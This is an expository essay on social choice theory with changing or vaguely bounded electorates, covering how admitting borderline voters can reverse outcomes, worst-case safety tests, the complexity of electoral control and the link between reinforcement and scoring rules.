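# Collective choice with a changing electorate: how far outcomes depend on who counts as a member

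## What does it mean for an electorate to have a vague boundary?

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Elections are the standard example, but the theory also covers a committee hiring a colleague or friends choosing a restaurant. It goes back to an eighteenth-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over who should win an election when the voters disagree. Philosophers, economists, mathematicians and political scientists have added to it since.

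Most theorists take the group as given and study how to combine its members' wishes. In a smaller branch of the theory, they compare a group's decisions before and after people join, people leave, or two groups merge. This comparison matters most when nobody can say exactly who belongs, as in a club with a handful of lapsed subscribers or a town with residents who spend half the year elsewhere. The unclear boundary is harmless if the club would reach the same decision whichever lapsed subscribers it counted as members. Otherwise, whoever chooses which of them count partly determines the decision.

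### Electorates, profiles and rules

Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule*, start from an infinite pool of potential voters and define an electorate as any finite, non-empty set drawn from that pool. The pool is infinite for convenience, so that there is always somebody else who could join. A profile lists the preferences of an electorate's members, usually as one ranking of the options per member. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) uses different terms, calling the possibly infinite pool the "electorate" and the finite set "voters".

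An ordinary voting rule works on one fixed group. Comparing groups requires what Peters (2017), in *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox*, calls a variable-electorate rule, a single function that assigns a winning option to every profile on every finite electorate. The same function covers a group of 21 and that group with one newcomer. This definition alone allows a function to treat different electorates in unrelated ways, such as using majority vote for odd-sized groups and the oldest member's choice for even-sized ones. To exclude such functions, theorists add conditions on how the outcomes for different electorates must be related.

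The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a compact example that shows several rules at work. Twenty-one people rank four options.

| Number of members | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality, each member votes for a favourite and the option with the most votes wins. A wins with 8 votes to B's 7 and C's 6, even though 13 of the 21 members rank A last. Under the Borda count, each member gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. Both are scoring rules, in which members give options points according to rank and the highest total wins. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest.

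Head-to-head majority compares the options two at a time. C beats A by 13 to 8, D by 14 to 7, and B by 11 to 10. An option that beats every other option in this way is a Condorcet winner, and here it is C. So the same people with the same preferences get A, B or C depending on the rule. (A Condorcet winner need not exist. Majorities can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a rule built on head-to-head votes then needs a fallback.)

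Two more rules need more information than a ranking provides. The first, the sum of utilities, adds up numbers that measure how good each option is for each member. Suppose two members rate a park at 6 and a library at 5, while a third rates the park at 1 and the library at 9. The park wins a majority vote by 2 to 1, but the library wins on the sum, by 19 to 13. This rule assumes that one person's 9 and another person's 6 lie on a common scale, an assumption many economists dislike.

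The median applies when the options are positions on a line. If five board members want a library to open for 20, 25, 30, 50 and 60 hours a week, the median is 30, because two members want fewer hours and two want more. An even-sized group has two middle positions, so the rule needs a convention for choosing between them. If every member prefers positions closer to their own ideal, no other position can beat the median in a head-to-head majority vote. This is Duncan Black's median voter theorem, which *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (Lageschulte and Nishimura, 2026) applies to groups that vote on their own membership.

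### Three kinds of outcome

How much a small change of membership can do depends a good deal on what kind of thing the rule delivers.

The first case is a choice of one option from a list. If two newcomers with the ranking B, C, D, A join the 21 people above, plurality gives B 9 votes and A 8, so the winner changes from A to B. In the head-to-head votes, B now beats C by 12 to 11 and beats A and D comfortably, so B replaces C as the Condorcet winner. B was already the Borda winner, and its lead grows to 50 points against 42. A change of the chosen option caused by a change of membership is a reversal, and it occurs here under two of the three rules. In both cases the old winner's margin, its lead over the nearest rival, was a single vote. Because there is no intermediate option between A and B, two extra people can change the outcome completely, for example from a bridge to a tunnel.

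A lottery over the options is less sensitive to changes in membership. The simplest version picks one member at random and adopts that person's favourite. With the original 21 members, A has a 38% chance, B 33% and C 29%. With the two newcomers, the chances become 35%, 39% and 26%. B overtakes A here too, but the change of leader has no special importance, because no probability moves by more than six percentage points. However, only the odds change gradually, since somebody still has to hold the draw and its result is a single option, such as a bridge or a tunnel.

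When the outcome is a point on a scale, a change in membership can shift it slightly, and the scale lets us measure how far. But the shift can also be large. If two people who want 60 hours join the library board, the median goes from 30 to 50, since no one on the board wanted anything in between. If the original five had wanted 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 hours, the same two newcomers would have moved it only from 30 to 31. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* extends rules for such outcomes to changing sets of voters much as Peters does for lists, by using one overall function that becomes an ordinary voting rule once the set of voters is fixed.

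### Core members and borderline members

Philosophers standardly call a term vague if it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. The difficulty lies in the word "tall", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* stresses that measuring him more carefully will not help. The entry also gives "When does a fertilized egg develop into a person?" as an example of a question that no investigation can settle.

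An electorate has a vague boundary when it has borderline members, people who belong to it on some reasonable ways of drawing the boundary but not on others. Its core members belong on all of them. Each reasonable way of drawing the boundary gives one precise electorate. This approach is modelled on the philosopher Kit Fine's influential account of vague language. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) proposed, roughly, that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on all ways of making it completely precise. By that standard, "She is a member" is true only of core members. Similarly, if a rule picks the bridge on every reasonable boundary, then "the group chose the bridge" is true without qualification, however vague the group.

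The borderline zone itself has vague edges. Twilight, for example, is the borderline between day and night, and nobody can say exactly when it begins. A few philosophers think this second layer of vagueness is an illusion, but anyone who writes down a definite list of borderline members is simplifying. Philosophers also disagree about what vagueness is. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that "tall" and "child" have sharp thresholds that people cannot discover. This dispute matters less here than it might seem, because a group with a deadline lacks an agreed boundary whether an undiscoverable sharp boundary exists or none does.

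The ancient paradox of the heap relies on the thought that one grain cannot make the difference between a heap and a non-heap. The same reasoning suggests that one day cannot make the difference between a child and an adult. Yet electoral law has to pick a day, and a person born just before midnight on the last eligible date may cast the deciding vote, so a difference in age too small to affect anyone's maturity can change the result.

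### Nested and free boundaries

Some boundaries are set by a threshold on a single scale, such as a voting age. Lowering the age from 18 to 17, and then to 16, adds voters without removing any. Each possible electorate therefore contains all the smaller ones, and the boundary is called nested. Fine calls the constraint at work penumbral connection, meaning that logical relations can hold even among borderline cases. For example, a shade on the border of pink and red may count as either, but never as both. In the same way, if age is all that matters, a person aged sixteen and a half may be in or out, but nobody can reasonably admit her and exclude somebody older.

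Other boundaries don't depend on a single scale. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, distinguishes words like "tall", where the question is where to set one threshold, from words like "intelligent", where it is also unclear which qualities count and how to weigh them. Membership of a town is vague in the second way. One borderline member owns a house in the town but is never there, another rents a room and lives there all the time, and a third grew up there and plans to return. People who weigh property, presence and ties differently will admit different combinations of these members. The boundary is free in the extreme case, where any subset of the borderline members may be admitted.

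With ten borderline members of different ages, a sliding threshold allows 11 possible electorates and a free boundary allows 1,024. Some cases fall in between. Lageschulte and Nishimura compare two kinds of vote. In one, a group may switch to any other set of voters. In the other, the electorate must include everyone whose views fall inside a convex window, meaning a region of opinion without gaps or dents. On a left-right line, such a window can shrink or grow at either end but cannot skip anyone, so five borderline members at each end allow 36 possible electorates.

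A free boundary can also admit only borderline members who agree with one another. Suppose the core members prefer X to Y by 11 to 9, and six borderline members, listed from oldest to youngest, favour X, Y, X, Y, X and Y. If they are admitted one at a time by lowering an age threshold, X leads at every step and wins the final count by 14 to 12. But a free boundary could admit only the three who favour Y, and Y would then win by 12 to 11.

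### The extrapolated volition of humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed an electorate larger than any country's. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) argues that a future superintelligent AI should first carry out what humankind would want on better reflection. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is box B, because he would have asked for it had he known. Extrapolated volition is what we would want, as individuals or as a group, if we had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had spent longer maturing in one another's company and "were more the people we wished we were". It is coherent to the extent that many people's extrapolated wishes agree. The extrapolation base is the set of individuals whose volitions are combined.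 The term comes from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea on a reference site. Both texts take the base to be the human beings alive at the time.

The phrase "human beings alive at the time" clearly covers billions of people, but it is vague at the edges. H. G. Wells wrote in 1908 that "every species is vague", and people already disagree about whether a fertilized egg counts. Death has doubtful cases too, such as cryonics patients, who are frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival. Arbital would include any who are retrievable. Other people are plainly human, but their volition is hard to extrapolate. Yudkowsky names infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, and observes that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan for growing into an adult. Non-biological minds may add to the list, since *Propositions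 Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that some digital minds could have grounds for claiming moral or political status. No single threshold orders all these cases. Someone who would include embryos might exclude software, and someone else might do the reverse, so the boundary of humanity looks closer to free than to nested.

### Whether the choice changes, and who loses by it

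Whether the chosen option changes when the boundary moves is a separate question from how much worse off that change would leave anyone, though the two are easily confused.

For a list of options, the first question has a clear answer and the second usually does not. When the two newcomers changed the plurality winner from A to B, 13 of the original 21 members got an option they liked better and 8 got one they liked less. Rankings show the direction of each change but not its size. The reversal matters little if A and B are nearly identical designs for the same bridge, but it matters a great deal to someone whose house would have stood under A and is demolished under B, even if the margin was one vote.

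On a scale it is the other way round. The point often moves when the membership does, so learning that it moved is not worth much, and the distance is what counts. Lageschulte and Nishimura mostly measure a member's utility by closeness: the nearer the outcome lies to the member's ideal point, the better for that member. On this measure the loss from a change of electorate is

loss = (distance from ideal point to new outcome) − (distance from ideal point to old outcome).

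When the library's hours went from 30 to 50, they moved 20 hours further from what one board member wanted, which was 20, and 20 hours closer to the 60 that another wanted. The formula works equally well for people not on the board. This matters when the boundary is vague, because borderline members who are left out still have to use the library.

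## What decides how far the outcome moves when the boundary moves?

When a group redraws its boundary, the effect on the outcome depends on how many borderline members come in, how differently they think from the core members, and how much pull the rule gives each of them. An average is the easiest place to see how the three factors combine. (The derivations here are original, need only arithmetic and use invented numbers.)

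### Moving an average

Suppose the library board drops the median and sets its opening hours by averaging its members' wishes. It has n core members, whose wishes average a, and k borderline members, whose wishes average b. Once everyone is in, the average is (na + kb)/(n + k), and subtracting the old average a gives

shift = k/(n + k) × (b − a).

The fraction is the newcomers' share of the enlarged board, and the bracket is the gap between the two groups' averages. If 100 core members want 30 hours on average and 10 borderline members want 52, admitting the 10 raises the average by 10/110 × 22, which is 2 hours. Admitting a thousand newcomers who also want 30 hours on average would not change it, while admitting a single newcomer who wants 52 would raise it by 13 minutes.

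Pull is hard to see in this formula because every member counts once. If the board gave borderline members half a vote each, ten of them would count as five, and the shift would fall from 2 hours to 5/105 × 22, or just over one hour. Half-votes reduce the effect, but the board would still have to decide who gets one.

### Reversing a vote

In a vote between two options, the newcomers have to overcome the winner's margin. Let d be their net lean against the winner, meaning the share of them who vote against it minus the share who vote for it. Then k newcomers cut the margin by k × d, and they reverse the result if

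k × d > margin.

Suppose 1,000 core members prefer a bridge to a tunnel by 520 to 480, a margin of 40. Sixty borderline members prefer the tunnel by 54 to 6, so d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and k × d is 60 × 0.8 = 48. That is more than 40, so the tunnel wins by 534 to 526. If the 60 split evenly, the bridge still wins by 40, with 550 votes to 510. The tunnel needs at least 51 of the 60, since 50 would produce a tie at 530 each.

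| Newcomers' split, against and for the winner | Net lean d | Newcomers needed to reverse a margin of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 0% | 1 | 41 |
| 90% to 10% | 0.8 | more than 50 |
| 60% to 40% | 0.2 | more than 200 |
| 52% to 48% | 0.04 | more than 1,000 |
| 50% to 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Newcomers who lean against the bridge as mildly as the core leans towards it, by 52% to 48%, would have to outnumber the core.

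The voting formula is the averaging formula with each vote for the bridge scored as +1 and each vote for the tunnel as −1. The core's average is 0.04 and the borderline members' average is −0.8, so admitting them shifts the overall average by 60/1,060 × (−0.84), or about −0.05. That shift is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, but it moves the average from just above zero to just below. Since a majority vote depends only on which side of zero the average falls, the result changes from the bridge to the tunnel.

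A large electorate gives no protection against this, because only proportions matter. With a margin equal to 4% of the core, a borderline group equal to 6% of the core and with a lean of 0.8 reverses the result in a club of 1,000 or a country of 100 million. (How likely so lopsided a group is to turn up is another matter. In many random models of voting, as Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, showed, the chance that B voters can swing an election with n voters is of the order of B/√n.)

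Pull varies more between voting rules than between averages. A newcomer can change the gap between two options by at most one vote under plurality, and by at most 3 points under the Borda count with four options. The core's leads are also larger under Borda, because each member hands out more points, so a fair comparison divides the lead by the most that one newcomer can change it. In the earlier example with 21 members, B led C by 6 Borda points, so two newcomers could at most have forced a tie. Under plurality, A led B by one vote, and two newcomers were enough to reverse that.

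Under the sum of utilities, a newcomer's effect on the outcome depends on how strongly they feel. In the earlier three-member example, the library beat the park 19 to 13. One newcomer who rated the park at 10 and the library at 3 would put the park ahead 23 to 22. In a majority vote, the same person would add one vote for the park, however strongly they felt.

### Why a borderline group can be large and unusual

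A small change in the membership criterion can admit many people at once, because people tend to cluster. Small steps are therefore not always as harmless as the paradox of the heap makes them look. Suppose a college town votes every June and requires a year's residence. Its 3,000 first-year students arrived in September, so they have lived there for nine months. Lowering the requirement from twelve months to ten admits hardly anyone, but lowering it from ten to eight admits all the students. In the formulas, k jumps from almost nothing to 3,000, although both changes are two months.

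The students probably also disagree with the rest of the town about rents and late buses. The trait that makes people borderline often gives them unusual interests as well. Owners of second homes are doubtful members of a town and have strong views about a tax on empty houses. Lapsed subscribers are doubtful members of a club and may well have lapsed because of the fee the club is about to vote on. (A digital mind with a million copies would be an extreme case, since the copies might all qualify together and all want the same thing.)

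This tendency has plenty of exceptions. For example, someone a day too young to vote thinks much like someone a day older. But the averaging formula uses the gap between the newcomers and the core as a whole, and seventeen-year-olds may still differ a great deal from an electorate with an average age of 50.

Statisticians have the same worry about survey samples, because people who can't be reached or refuse to take part may differ from those who respond. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, examined how much a study's conclusions could change if a small part of its data were missing. They reversed findings from several economics papers by removing less than 1% of the sample. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other findings survived the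 removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. The fragile findings had a weak effect relative to the noise in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change that. Similarly, in the voting formula, the share of newcomers needed to reverse the outcome depends on the margin and the lean, not on the size of the electorate.

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two AI language models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two AI models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first. Most of the ranking platforms they examined were sensitive to losing a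 very small fraction of votes. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller comparison of the same kind, were notably less sensitive, probably because it uses expert judges and carefully constructed prompts.

The 0.003% is a worst case that Huang and colleagues had to search for, and an honest disagreement about membership would be unlikely to hit on it. But somebody who could choose the boundary after seeing the votes could search for such a case deliberately.

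### Why the narrowest and widest boundaries are not enough

Checking that the same option wins with only the core members and with every borderline member included is not enough, because a different option can win at a boundary in between, even when the boundary is nested. Suppose 100 core members prefer x to y by 52 to 48. Loosening the criterion a little admits ten people, who favour y by 8 to 2, so y wins by 56 to 54. Loosening it further admits another twenty, who favour x by 17 to 3, so x wins again by 71 to 59.

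| Electorate | Votes for x | Votes for y | x's margin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 52 | 48 | +4 | x |
| Core and first layer | 54 | 56 | −2 | y |
| Core and both layers | 71 | 59 | +12 | x |

Adding the first layer changes x's margin by −6, and adding the second changes it by +14. The group gets x with the narrowest and widest boundaries but y with the middle one, which may well be the most natural choice. If all the layers favor the same option, the margin only rises or only falls, so counting votes at the two extremes is enough. Otherwise the group has to find the lowest point the margin reaches as the boundary widens.

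With a nested boundary, the group can easily check every possible electorate, since even 60 borderline members give only 61. It applies its rule to each one and sees whether the winner ever changes. This works for any rule with a quick count, however complicated the rule is otherwise.

### A safety test for free boundaries

When the boundary is free, there are far too many possible electorates to check in this way. With 60 borderline members, there are 2⁶⁰ possible electorates, more than a billion billion. Broderick and colleagues faced the same problem with data. There are over a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, and trying them all at one second each would take more than 33 years.

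For scoring rules there is a shortcut. Take the core's winner, x, and one rival, y. A borderline member who gives y more points than x cuts x's lead by the difference. Any other borderline member leaves the lead alone or adds to it. The worst boundary for x against y therefore admits everybody who gives y more points and nobody else. This leads to a test:

x is safe if, for every rival y, x's lead over y among the core members is greater than the sum of the points by which borderline members favour y over x.

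The sum covers only the borderline members who favour y. Those who favour x do not offset it, because a free boundary can leave them out. If x fails the test against some rival y, then x at best ties with y when the boundary admits exactly the borderline members in the sum. So, provided that every combination of borderline members is a reasonable electorate, x fails the test only if there is a reasonable electorate in which it does not win outright.

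The bridge had a margin of 40 among the core. If the 60 borderline members split evenly, only 30 oppose the bridge, so it wins wherever the boundary is drawn. If 15 support it and 45 oppose it, the bridge still wins by 535 to 525 when everybody is admitted. But because 45 is more than 40, the tunnel wins by 525 to 520 if only the opponents are admitted.

With more than two options, the test requires one sum for each rival. Take the 21 members in the earlier example, where B won the Borda count, and suppose there are three borderline members.

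| Borderline member's ranking | Points in favour of C over B | Points in favour of A over B | Points in favour of D over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, D, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D, A, B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, D, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B's lead among the core | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Every lead exceeds the sum above it, so B wins on all eight possible boundaries. A fourth borderline member with the ranking C, A, D, B would raise the first sum to 7, and B would no longer win on every boundary. If the group admitted the three borderline members who rank C first and left out the one who ranks B first, C would win by 47 points to 46.

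Groups often decide membership for whole categories, such as all students or all owners of second homes. The test still works if the categories don't overlap. Each category then counts as one block, and its effect is the difference between its members' votes for and against. If 25 students oppose the bridge and 10 support it, adding them cuts the bridge's margin by 15. The sum leaves out categories that favour the bridge on balance.

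A failed test shows that some boundary overturns the result, but it may be only one of many possible boundaries. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) poses the finer problem of counting the sets of added voters that leave a given option the winner. In the earlier example, the core prefers X to Y by 11 to 9, and there are three borderline members on each side. X wins on 57 of the 64 possible boundaries, ties on 6, and loses on 1. A group might reasonably accept those odds, but they hold only if all 64 boundaries are equally plausible, which few people would insist on.

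### Controlling an election by adding or deleting voters

Computer scientists call this subject electoral control and usually assume that someone is cheating. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1992), in *How hard is it to control an election?*, imagined a chair who knows how everybody will vote, wants a particular option to win, and can add some unregistered voters or delete some registered ones. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, added a chair who only wants to stop a particular option from winning. Both problems limit how many voters the chair may add. Either one describes a free boundary if the registered voters are the core, the unregistered voters are the borderline members, and the limit is high enough to admit them all.

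An honest group faces both of the chair's problems. It solves the blocking problem when it checks whether any boundary would stop the current winner from winning. To learn which other options could win on some boundary, it must also solve the problem of making a given option win, once for each of those options.

Researchers in this field count a problem as easy if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Many of the hard ones are NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and a method for one would give a method for all. For adding voters, the results look like this:

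| Rule | Can some set of added voters stop the current winner? | Can some set make a chosen option win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Approval (most "yes" votes wins) | easy | hard |
| Condorcet winner | easy | hard |
| Borda count | easy, by the safety test | hard |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | hard | hard |

The blocking problem is easy in the first four rows because, as in the safety test, the chair can try one rival at a time. For the Condorcet winner, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe call a rival "lucky" if the winner's head-to-head margin over that rival is no greater than the number of unregistered voters who prefer the rival. One lucky rival is enough to unseat the winner. In the example with 21 members, C beat B by one vote, so the two newcomers who preferred B made B lucky.

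Making a chosen option win is harder because it has to beat all its rivals at once. If the chosen option is y, a voter who ranks the options z, y, x helps it against x but hurts it against z. The chair has to find a combination of voters that puts y ahead of every rival. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, classified a broad class of scoring rules by the difficulty of this problem and found only four easy types, one of which includes plurality. The problem is easy when a voter's favourite gets 2 points, the last choice 0 and every other option 1, but raising the favourite's score to 3 makes it NP-complete.

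Working out which voters to admit to get a desired result can be computationally harder when they must be admitted in whole categories. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017), under plurality with categories that don't overlap, this remains easy if the aim is to block an option but becomes hard if the aim is to make a chosen option win.

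The Copeland rule gives an option one point for each rival it beats head-to-head and usually half a point for a tie. In *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) proved that both problems are hard for this rule, whether the chair adds voters or deletes them. (They also corrected a mistake in the 1992 proof that deleting voters to produce a chosen Condorcet winner is hard.) Simple addition does not work under Copeland because a rival overtakes the winner when the results of whole contests change, and changing each contest may require different voters. So a group that uses Copeland with a free boundary may be unable to tell whether moving the boundary would change the outcome.

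These results are reassuring if the worry is cheating, because a chair who cannot work out which voters to add cannot rig the vote that way. They are still bad news for an honest group with a vague boundary, which might adopt a damaging boundary by chance even if no one could find it deliberately.

These hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, and approximate answers are sometimes good enough. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) studies how closely a fast method can approximate the smallest number of voters the chair must add or delete to make a chosen option win. Under approval voting, a fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. When the chosen option must be the Condorcet winner, the paper proves that no fast method can guarantee even an approximate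 answer, on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

Parliaments often use rules that depend on an agenda. In the amendment procedure, common in the United States and the United Kingdom, the first two proposals face each other in a majority vote, the winner faces the third, and so on. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, treats adding and deleting voters as persuading members to attend or to abstain. The difficulty of computing which voters to add or delete can depend on the agenda. For example, blocking a proposal by adding voters is a manageable problem if only a few other proposals come before it. Yang also cites experiments in which computers quickly solved realistic cases of many theoretically hard election problems. Even for Copeland, Faliszewski and colleagues give efficient methods for elections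 with few options or few voters, so a town that uses it to choose between four library sites could still check whether moving its boundary would change the result.

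## If two groups agree, do they still agree when merged?

A town with an unclear boundary may know what each part of its population would choose without knowing how every borderline member ranks the options. Under several well-known voting rules, this isn't enough to determine what the parts would choose together, even when they agree. The permanent residents and the students might each choose a bridge when voting separately, but reject it when voting together.

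One of them is instant runoff. The option with the fewest first places drops out, its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, and this continues until one option remains. Suppose 13 residents and 13 students rank a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry.

| Ranking, best to worst | Residents | Students | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge, tunnel, ferry | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| tunnel, bridge, ferry | 3 | 6 | 9 |
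| ferry, bridge, tunnel | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Among the residents, the tunnel drops out first and its 3 votes go to the bridge, which beats the ferry by 7 to 6. Among the students, the ferry drops out first and the bridge beats the tunnel by 7 to 6. But when all 26 vote together, the bridge, which won in both groups, has the fewest first-choice votes and drops out. The tunnel then beats the ferry by 17 to 9.

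### Reinforcement

Reinforcement is the condition that excludes such cases. Let P and P′ be the profiles of two electorates with no member in common, P + P′ the profile of the merged electorate, and f(P) the set of winning options, which contains several options if there is a tie. The rule f satisfies reinforcement if

f(P + P′) = f(P) ∩ f(P′) whenever f(P) and f(P′) have an option in common.

The right-hand side contains the options that win in both groups. If the residents are tied between the bridge and the tunnel and the students choose the bridge, the merged group must choose the bridge alone. If the residents choose the bridge and the students the tunnel, the condition requires nothing at all. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, lists other names for the same idea, including separability, elimination and consistency. (In the theory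 of fair division, "consistency" means something else.)

Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because an option's points in the merged group are the sum of its points in the two groups. If the bridge has at least as many points as the tunnel in each group, it has at least as many in the merged group, and a strict lead in either group gives it a strict lead overall. Ranking options by the sum of utilities satisfies reinforcement for the same reason.

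The condition also excludes rules that treat different electorates in unrelated ways. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) gives the example of a rule that uses plurality in odd-sized groups but, in even-sized groups, selects every option with at least one first-place vote. Suppose one group of three casts two first-place votes for a and one for b, and another casts two for a and one for c. Each group chooses a alone, but when they merge into a group of six, a, b and c all win.

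### Copying an electorate

A rule is homogeneous if replacing every member with the same number of identical copies leaves the outcome unchanged, so that only proportions matter. Any rule that satisfies reinforcement and ignores voters' names is homogeneous. Under such a rule, a copy of an electorate has the same winners as the original, so merging the two must give those winners again.

Rounding can make real elections violate homogeneity slightly. *Phragmén's and Thiele's Election Methods* (Janson 2016) notes that under the single transferable vote, a method for filling several seats, the number of votes needed to win a seat is usually rounded to a whole number. Sweden's version of another method rounds its intermediate calculations to two decimal places. The effect of the rounding disappears as the number of votes grows.

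The other condition, continuity or "overwhelming majorities", applies when a large group absorbs a small one. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) define it roughly as requiring that, for any profiles P and P′, once enough copies of P are merged with P′, every winner of the merged electorate is also a winner under P. A fixed group of newcomers can then break a tie in a sufficiently large electorate but can't otherwise change the outcome.

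Under plurality, a group's sole winner still wins when enough copies of that group merge with any other group, but this can fail if ties are broken by second places. Suppose one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Options a and b have one first place each, and b wins the tie-break because it has a second place and a has none. If a million copies of this pair are merged with one more voter who ranks the options a, b, c, then a wins by 1,000,001 first places to 1,000,000. Adding more copies of the pair would not make b win, because a would still lead by one first place.

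Continuity protects a group with a vague boundary less than it seems to, because it applies when the number of newcomers stays fixed while the core multiplies. A town with twice as many core members probably has twice as many borderline members too.

### Profiles as points

Reinforcement has a geometrical meaning, which explains why it helps and where it stops helping. If a rule ignores names and is homogeneous, its outcome depends only on the share of members who hold each ranking. Three options have six possible rankings, so an electorate can be described by six shares and plotted as a point in space. Merging n core members with k newcomers gives a point on the straight line between the two groups' points, k/(n + k) of the way from the core to the newcomers. This is the same averaging formula as before, applied to whole profiles instead of opening hours.

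Now suppose that x wins at both ends of such a line. Any point between them with fractional shares corresponds to some number of copies of one group merged with some number of copies of the other. By homogeneity, x wins among the copies of each group, and by reinforcement it wins when they merge. So x wins all along the line. A region that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. (Strictly, the argument covers only fractions, because nobody can copy an electorate √2 times.)

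Under instant runoff, the region where the bridge wins has a dent, and the line from the residents to the students passes through it. Adding 13 students to the 13 residents changes the winner from the bridge to the tunnel. Adding 39 students with the same mix of opinions, instead of 13, makes the bridge win again, because the ferry now has the fewest first places and the bridge beats the tunnel by 31 to 21. Under a rule that satisfies reinforcement, if admitting people with a certain mix of opinions stops x from winning, admitting more people with the same mix cannot make x win again.

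But a boundary that widens in layers need not follow a straight line. In the earlier example, x won with the narrowest and widest boundaries and y won in between, even though the rule was majority voting between two options, which satisfies reinforcement. The winner changed twice because voters in the two layers had different opinions.

### Why reinforcement leads to scoring rules

J. H. Smith and H. P. Young showed in the 1970s that, under certain conditions, a rule that satisfies reinforcement must work by adding up points. As Merlin recounts, Smith published a theorem in 1973 for rules that rank all the options, and Young gave a shorter proof in 1974 and a version for rules that choose winners in 1975. Young's 1975 theorem concerns rules that take one ranking from each voter. Such a rule satisfies anonymity (voters' names don't matter), neutrality (options' names don't matter) and reinforcement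 if and only if it is a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. If the rule is also continuous, it is a single scoring rule without these tie-breaks.

The proof is easiest to follow for rules that rank the options. Reinforcement then applies to each pair of options. If a ranks above b in one group and at least level with b in the other, then a ranks above b in the merged group.

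1. Take two options, a and b, and count how many more times a appears than b in first place, in second place and so on. For two voters with the ranking b, a, c and one with the ranking a, b, c, the differences are −1, +1 and 0.
2. If all the differences are zero, a and b must tie. Such a profile breaks down into small blocks in which a and b play interchangeable roles, like one voter with a, c, b and another with b, c, a. Neutrality and anonymity force a tie in each block, and reinforcement carries the tie over to the whole.
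3. Two profiles with the same differences therefore give the same verdict on a and b, so the list of differences is all that matters.
4. By reinforcement, the lists that put a ahead form a convex region. The lists that put b ahead form its mirror image. A flat wall can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap.
5. A flat wall has an equation, and the numbers in it are the scores for first place, second place and so on. By neutrality, the same scores apply to every pair of options.

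On the boundary, a and b have equal points. Either they tie everywhere on it, or the same argument gives another set of scores that breaks the ties. Continuity rules out the extra scores, so a and b tie everywhere on the boundary.

The theorem does not guarantee that the scores are sensible. A rule that elects whichever option has the most last places satisfies all the conditions, and so does a rule under which all options always tie. A mild extra condition called faithfulness, which requires a lone voter to get their favourite, excludes both.

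Anonymity matters more, because it rules out giving borderline members half a vote. Goto notes that plurality with unequal but fixed voter weights satisfies neutrality and reinforcement and fails only anonymity. So two groups that agree will still agree when merged, even if some members have half-votes. Half-votes do treat members unequally, which a group may or may not mind.

*Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (Myerson 1995) derives scoring rules from reinforcement, overwhelming majorities and neutrality without requiring voters to submit rankings. Its framework also assumes anonymity. Ballots can take any form, such as a list of approved options or a mark out of ten, and a scoring rule is any rule in which each possible ballot gives a fixed number of points to each option. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* drops the anonymity requirement.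 It uses reinforcement and two other conditions to single out rules that turn each ballot into a set of endorsements and elect the option with the most endorsements, as approval voting and plurality both do.

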